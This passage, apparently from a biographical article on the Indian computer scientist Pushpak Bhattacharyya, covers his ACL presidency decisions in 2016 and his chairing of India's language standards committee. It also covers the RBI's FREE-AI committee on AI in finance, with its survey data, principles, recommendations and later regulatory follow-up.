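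The conference went to Vancouver instead. Rasmussen was one of its two local organisers, so the result was close to the fallback plan. In his next report, part of ACL's *2016Q3 Reports* (2016), Bhattacharyya gave the hotel and dates but did not explain why the Argentine bid had failed. He also raised the questions of how to order the deadlines for long and short papers and whether several conferences should issue a joint call for workshops, both for the committee's meeting in Berlin that August. By the end of the year, the 2017 conference had a single deadline for both kinds of paper.

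### Decisions in 2016

The executive committee made several lasting changes while Bhattacharyya chaired it. The society's log of resolutions, kept by ACL, includes these:

| Date in 2016 | Decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Accept in principle all seven recommendations of a committee on equity and diversity |
| 23 August | Record talks at four major conferences on video and link to them from the ACL's online archive of papers |
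| 12 September | Publish minutes of executive meetings, leaving out sensitive matters |
| 14 September | Ask members to approve a larger nominating committee |
| 18 October | Adopt an anti-harassment policy |
| 24 November | Adopt whistleblower, conflict-of-interest and document-retention policies |

The change to the nominating committee had the most effect on who would run the society. Until then, three past presidents had chosen the official candidates. The amendment added six ACL fellows, senior researchers honoured by the society, to the committee, and members ratified it before the end of the year. The later rules require ACL to aim for a committee with at least three women, three men and two people from each of the society's three world regions.

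This reform began before Bhattacharyya's presidency. In November 2015, when Manning was president, the executive committee set up a group to review nominations and asked it to report by the following June. The anti-harassment policy still lacked a working complaints procedure when Bhattacharyya left office. The committee started a group to design one in January 2017 and approved the result in December 2018.

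The log lists what the committee passed, but not who proposed each measure or how individual members voted. As chairman, Bhattacharyya shared responsibility for these decisions and helped bring them to a vote, but there is no basis for calling any of them his own idea.

### The claim about global reach

In its memorial statement, the ACL executive committee credited Bhattacharyya with leadership that "expanded our global reach" but gave no examples. He didn't file a separate president's report in the summer of 2016. The ACL index of that season's reports lists only his update on the Vancouver conference under his name.

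Membership did grow, reaching nearly 3,000 at the end of 2016, more than in any earlier year, according to ACL's *Newsletter 2016* (2016). The newsletter did not break the total down by country, so the increase could have come largely from places where the ACL was already strong. The decision to record talks is a more direct example, since it helped researchers who could not afford to travel, but the committee made that decision and the society paid for it.

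Asia also became more prominent in the society. Both official candidates for vice-president-elect in 2016 worked there, Kam-Fai Wong in Hong Kong and Ming Zhou at Microsoft Research Asia, according to the secretary's summer report to the ACL. Zhou won. The nominating committee still consisted of past presidents, so Bhattacharyya, who was not yet one, was not on it. The 2018 conference went to Melbourne because it was the Asia-Pacific region's turn. In ACL's *2016Q1 Reports* (2016), the secretary had already announced a call for bids limited to that region. Joakim Nivre, the vice-president, was responsible for the conference.

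The largest institutional change in the region was a new Asia-Pacific chapter, alongside the existing ones for Europe and North America. The executive committee approved it in November 2017, after Bhattacharyya's presidency but while he was still entitled to a seat as past president. He had also become the committee's representative to the Asian Federation of Natural Language Processing in February 2015, so he was well placed to help.

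By the summer of 2016, however, Haifeng Wang of the Chinese company Baidu was reporting to the ACL as that representative. Later that year the society made Wang a fellow, partly for contributing to "the growth of the ACL in Asia". The resolutions and officers' reports from these years do not connect Bhattacharyya with the new chapter. They credit him by name with only one specific attempt to take the society somewhere new, the failed Buenos Aires bid.

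## Government committees and his public views on AI

Bhattacharyya chaired two official committees in the last years of his life. One dealt with Indian languages on computers, his own field, and the other with the use of AI in finance.

### The language standards committee

Analytics India Magazine reported that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology had appointed Bhattacharyya chairman of the National Committee on Indian Language Standards. The magazine didn't date the appointment, but it was probably around 2024, because the article described his paper on emotion detection, published about then, as recent. The committee had one year to assess how well computers handled India's 23 official languages, presumably the 22 in the constitution plus English.

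Its remit covered fonts, search, language technology applications and encoding, the system of numbers that computers use to represent letters. Encoding can affect search because certain letters in Indian scripts can be encoded in more than one way, so a search can miss a word that looks identical on the screen.

It is unclear what the committee produced. Neither Kunchukuttan nor IIT Kanpur mentioned it in their tributes. But Kunchukuttan also left out the much better-known finance committee, so the language committee's absence from the tributes is weak evidence that it achieved nothing.

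### The FREE-AI committee

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, announced a committee on AI in finance on 6 December 2024 and set it up on 26 December. The committee was to write a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence (FREE-AI). The final report (Reserve Bank of India, 2025) lists eight members.

| Member | Position |
|---|---|
| Pushpak Bhattacharyya, chairman | Professor of computer science, IIT Bombay |
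| Debjani Ghosh | Fellow at NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and former president of the technology trade body NASSCOM |
| Balaraman Ravindran | Head of the school of data science and AI, IIT Madras |
| Abhishek Singh | Senior official, Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology |
| Rahul Matthan | Partner at the law firm Trilegal |
| Anjani Rathor | Chief digital experience officer, HDFC Bank |
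| Sree Hari Nagaralu | Head of security AI research, Microsoft India |
| Suvendu Pati, secretary | Chief general manager for financial technology, RBI |

The RBI asked the committee to find out how far financial firms had adopted AI, review how other countries regulated it, identify the risks and recommend rules for firms to follow. Between February and May 2025 the committee consulted 19 organisations and individuals, none of them a consumer or borrowers' group. They included the State Bank of India, Microsoft, Infosys and Nandan Nilekani, whose foundation had funded AI4Bharat. The committee's staff separately met 58 companies, mostly banks, lenders and technology firms.

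The RBI published the report on 13 August 2025.

### How financial firms were using AI

The committee's main evidence came from two RBI surveys in the first half of 2025. The larger one covered 612 banks and other supervised firms, which held close to 90% of the sector's assets. Of these, 127 (20.8%) were using or developing AI. The smallest urban cooperative banks reported no use, while 27% of the 171 non-bank finance companies reported some. Large banks had gone further, but mostly with simple rule-based systems.

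For the second survey, the RBI questioned 76 firms in more depth and then interviewed technology chiefs at 55 of them. About two-thirds were exploring generative AI, mainly through experiments such as chatbots for their own staff. They were reluctant to use it with customers because of sensitive data, possible bias and decisions they couldn't explain.

The larger survey also asked what the 127 firms did to keep their systems under control.

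| Safeguard | Share of the 127 firms |
|---|---|
| Retrained models periodically | 37% |
| Tested for bias and fairness | 35% |
| Kept a person involved in decisions | 28% |
| Watched for changes in the data or in the model's accuracy | 21% |
| Kept audit logs | 18% |
| Used tools that show why a model gave an answer | 15% |
| Carried out regular audits | 14% |

These figures may overstate the problem. Some firms were still developing their first system, and a program with fixed rules needs less monitoring than one that learns from data. But firms that did test for bias usually stopped once the system was in use, which is when it could start to harm customers.

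The committee reported that 68 firms in the smaller survey, or 85%, wanted a regulatory framework, though 68 out of 76 would be 89%.

### The principles and recommendations

The committee called its seven principles "sutras", after the Sanskrit word for thread:

1. **Trust is the foundation.** AI should strengthen public trust in the financial system.
2. **People first.** People should have the final say and be able to override AI, and customers should know when they are dealing with it.
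3. **Innovation over restraint.** Regulators and firms should encourage responsible uses of AI.
4. **Fairness and equity.** AI should not discriminate, and it should help more people get financial services.
5. **Accountability.** A firm that uses AI is responsible for the results, however automated the system is.
6. **Understandable by design.** Firms should be able to understand what their systems produce.
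7. **Safety, resilience and sustainability.** Systems should be secure, cope with failures and use energy sparingly.

The 26 recommendations fall into six groups. The first three groups in the table are meant to encourage the use of AI and the other three to control its risks, with 13 recommendations for each purpose.

| Group | Number | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 5 | Shared financial data, a place to test new systems, public funding, Indian AI models for finance, and AI in public digital services |
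| Policy | 4 | Regular reviews of the rules, lighter requirements for AI that widens access to finance, leniency after a first failure, and a permanent advisory committee |
| Capacity | 4 | Training for directors, staff and regulators, shared lessons, and awards |
| Governance | 4 | An AI policy approved by each firm's board, controls on data and models, and risk checks before launch |
| Protection | 5 | Consumer safeguards, cybersecurity, deliberate attempts to make systems fail, backup plans, and incident reports |
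| Assurance | 4 | Lists of all AI systems in use, audits, public disclosure, and a testing toolkit |

The most expensive proposal was a fund for shared data, computing and research. The committee suggested that the RBI start it with 50 billion rupees and consider adding 10 billion a year for five years. It wanted the money treated as a long-term public investment, without a strict requirement to earn a return. It argued that small banks and cooperatives would otherwise fall further behind the large ones.

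### An example: deciding who gets a loan

Suppose a bank wants to use an AI model to approve or refuse personal loans. Under the committee's proposals, it would go through these steps:

1. **Policy.** The bank's board approves an AI policy that sorts uses by risk. Loan decisions go in the high-risk category, along with systems that can move customers' money.
2. **Approval.** A team independent of the developers checks the data, looks for bias and makes sure the model doesn't use sensitive personal characteristics. The bank also tries to make the model fail, at least every six months.
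3. **Decision.** The bank tells applicants that they are dealing with AI and lets them switch to a person. Its staff can override the model.
4. **Audit.** The bank's auditors check the data, the model and its decisions, and confirm that staff can stop it. Because lending is high-risk, outside experts audit it too.
5. **Disclosure.** In its annual report and on its website, the bank describes where it uses AI, how it protects customers and how it handled complaints.
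6. **Complaint.** An applicant can take a refusal to a member of staff and challenge it. If the model caused a loss, the bank pays compensation. It also reports the incident to the regulator.

Explanation is the weakest part of this for the applicant. The sixth principle requires that the bank understand its model's decisions, but not that the customer does. The committee called it "desirable" for customers to be able to challenge decisions and ask for clarification, and suggested that the RBI add a way to contest decisions to its existing customer-service rules. It set no deadline for a reply and did not specify what reasons a bank must give. Without reasons, an applicant would struggle to tell an unfair refusal from an ordinary one.

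The committee was also inconsistent about how risky such lending was. It put credit decisions in the highest risk category in its recommendations, but when discussing the survey it listed them among common uses that "typically involved lower risks". Credit decisions made up 13.7% of the 583 AI applications that firms reported, second only to customer support.

The committee wanted lighter compliance requirements for AI that helped first-time borrowers, for example with loans under 100,000 rupees. Lenders could judge applicants with no credit history by their utility payments or phone use. They would still have to treat applicants fairly and avoid hidden charges and predatory lending, but the committee didn't say which checks they could skip.

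### Innovation over restraint

The committee's third principle, and the one most open to dispute, is that "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint" if all else is equal.

The committee considered failure to adopt AI a risk, because criminals were already using it and AI was often the only effective defence. It also said that slow adoption could keep poor and rural customers out of formal banking, and that if regulators punished every mistake, developers might restrict their systems until they were no longer useful.

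The committee therefore proposed that a firm's first failure should not automatically lead to full supervisory action if the firm had carried out audits, reported incidents and followed other safeguards. Supervisors would give it a chance to fix the problem. Firms would lose this leniency for repeated failures or gross negligence, and they would have to compensate customers in every case. The committee took a similar approach to incident reports, modelled on aviation, so that firms would admit problems early and others could learn from them.

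The main objection is that lenders would get the benefit of the doubt while borrowers bore the harm. A lender using a biased model could refuse thousands of people before anyone noticed, and supervisors might still count this as one failure. The committee itself acknowledged that harm from AI sometimes becomes visible only after it has affected several people. Compensation would not help applicants who never learned that the model was biased against them, and first-time borrowers may be the least likely to complain.

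The conditions on leniency partly address this objection. Only 14% of firms using or developing AI carried out regular audits in 2025, so most would not have qualified, and the prospect of leniency would give them a reason to start auditing. But the principle is little help in hard cases, where all else is seldom equal. A regulator can't use it to decide how much extra risk of discrimination to accept in return for giving more people access to credit.

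The choice of people consulted may also have affected the balance. The committee said it put special emphasis on innovation because of the surveys and its meetings with stakeholders, most of whom were companies that sold or used AI, or their advisers.

### What happened to the report

Bhattacharyya died less than eight weeks after the report came out. IIT Kanpur's obituary said he "was serving as" the committee's chairman, but the committee had submitted its report by 13 August, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the Committee to develop a Framework* (2025), so its work was finished. The permanent committee it recommended would have been a new body. The language committee's one-year term had probably ended as well, which left his professorship at IIT Bombay as his main public post.

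In November 2025 the IT ministry adopted the seven principles in its *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which apply them to the whole economy. Ravindran, a member of the FREE-AI committee, chaired the group that drafted the guidelines. The guidelines were the widest use of the committee's work, but they are voluntary, and the principles are too general to settle many practical questions.

On 24 June 2026, the RBI moved towards more detailed requirements by publishing draft guidance on the risks of models, including AI, that financial firms use to make decisions. The Reserve Bank of India's *RBI invites public comments on the draft 'Guidance on Regulatory Principles'* (2026) cited the FREE-AI report as background, along with an earlier draft on credit models from August 2024. The RBI had therefore begun this work before Bhattacharyya's committee existed, so the guidance can't be credited entirely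 to the committee.

Several parts of the draft resembled the committee's proposals. Firms would have to be able to shut down a harmful AI model immediately, according to Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI 'kill switch'* (2026). The DSCI (2026), an industry body for data security, wrote in a summary that firms would also have to tell customers when AI drove a financial decision.

The RBI issued the final guidance on 3 December 2026. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) described its main requirements, which would affect the bank in the loan example in several ways:

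- A committee of the board has to approve any high-risk model, and the bank has to review its risk ratings at least once a year.
- The bank needs an independent check of a model it buys, even if the seller has already tested it.
- Staff must be able to override, suspend or switch off an AI system, and reviewers should watch for people relying on it too much.
- The bank remains accountable for the results, including those of a model from another company.

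EconoTimes did not mention the draft's rule on telling customers about AI, so it is unclear whether the rule was kept. The guidance mainly covers how firms control their models. Proposals such as the research fund and leniency after a first failure would need separate decisions. The RBI said more AI requirements might follow but gave no timetable.

The RBI also proposed data management rules that would require financial firms to have a board-level data governance committee, according to ANI's *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs* (2026). The FREE-AI committee had also recommended stronger data controls, but regulators have many other reasons to want them, so the similarity is not enough to show that FREE-AI influenced the proposal.

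RBI governor Sanjay Malhotra's view of innovation was similar to the committee's. In an August 2026 speech, he urged banks to adopt AI responsibly and said it could bring more people into the financial system, according to Prokerala's *AI can make more Indians bankable, to shape this decade of banking* (2026). He called AI a capability to harness and "not merely" a risk to contain, according to TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans*.

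### His own views on AI

The FREE-AI report is a joint text, and its table of contents lists no foreword by the chairman. Bhattacharyya's interview with Analytics India Magazine at the time of his language committee appointment is a better guide to his own views.

He traced his interest in AI to his undergraduate years at IIT Kharagpur, when he saw a circuit board that could add two numbers. It amazed him that a lifeless collection of electronic parts could make decisions. His master's thesis at IIT Kanpur was on translation from Sanskrit to Hindi. He said he was one of the few NLP researchers to give linguistics and computation equal weight.

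His main proposal was to build what he called "trinity" models, each handling one language, one task and one subject. One might answer Konkani questions about farming, and another might judge whether Manipuri comments about railway bookings were positive or negative. He argued that such small models were easier to build and that developers could later connect them into a larger one.

The same idea appears under the same name in the FREE-AI report. The committee's examples included a model that answers questions in Marathi about credit risk for small businesses. Bhattacharyya probably brought the idea to the committee, and it is the clearest sign of his influence on the report.

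Trinity models suit languages with little data, because a narrow task needs fewer examples and less computing power. But covering 22 languages, ten tasks and ten subjects would take 2,200 models, each needing maintenance. Much of Bhattacharyya's own research aimed to help models learn from related languages, which separate models can't easily do. Kunchukuttan pointed out in 2025 that a single compact model can now serve many languages, and often works well even in those with little data. The case for trinity models therefore depends on how well developers can connect them, and Bhattacharyya did not explain in the interview how they would do this.

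He said less about the limits of LLMs. In the interview he argued that small models were practical, but he did not claim that large ones would fail. The FREE-AI committee went further, warning that general-purpose LLMs, trained mainly on English and Western data, might handle India's languages poorly, could invent false information, and were hard to audit. As chairman he shared responsibility for those warnings, but they are not his own words.

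Kunchukuttan remembered Bhattacharyya as a supporter of open data who believed that good systems needed carefully annotated text and linguists' knowledge. These views are about how to build language technology well and don't show how strictly he wanted governments to regulate it.

Bhattacharyya appears to have said little in public about catastrophic risks from AI or about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Neither subject came up in the interview or in Kunchukuttan's account of his ideas. The FREE-AI committee considered some large-scale dangers, such as AI systems colluding on prices or many firms' models reacting to a crisis in the same way. It also wanted firms to be able to instantly shut down any AI system that threatened serious harm. But the RBI had asked only about finance, so the report is weak evidence of whether its chairman worried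 about wider dangers.
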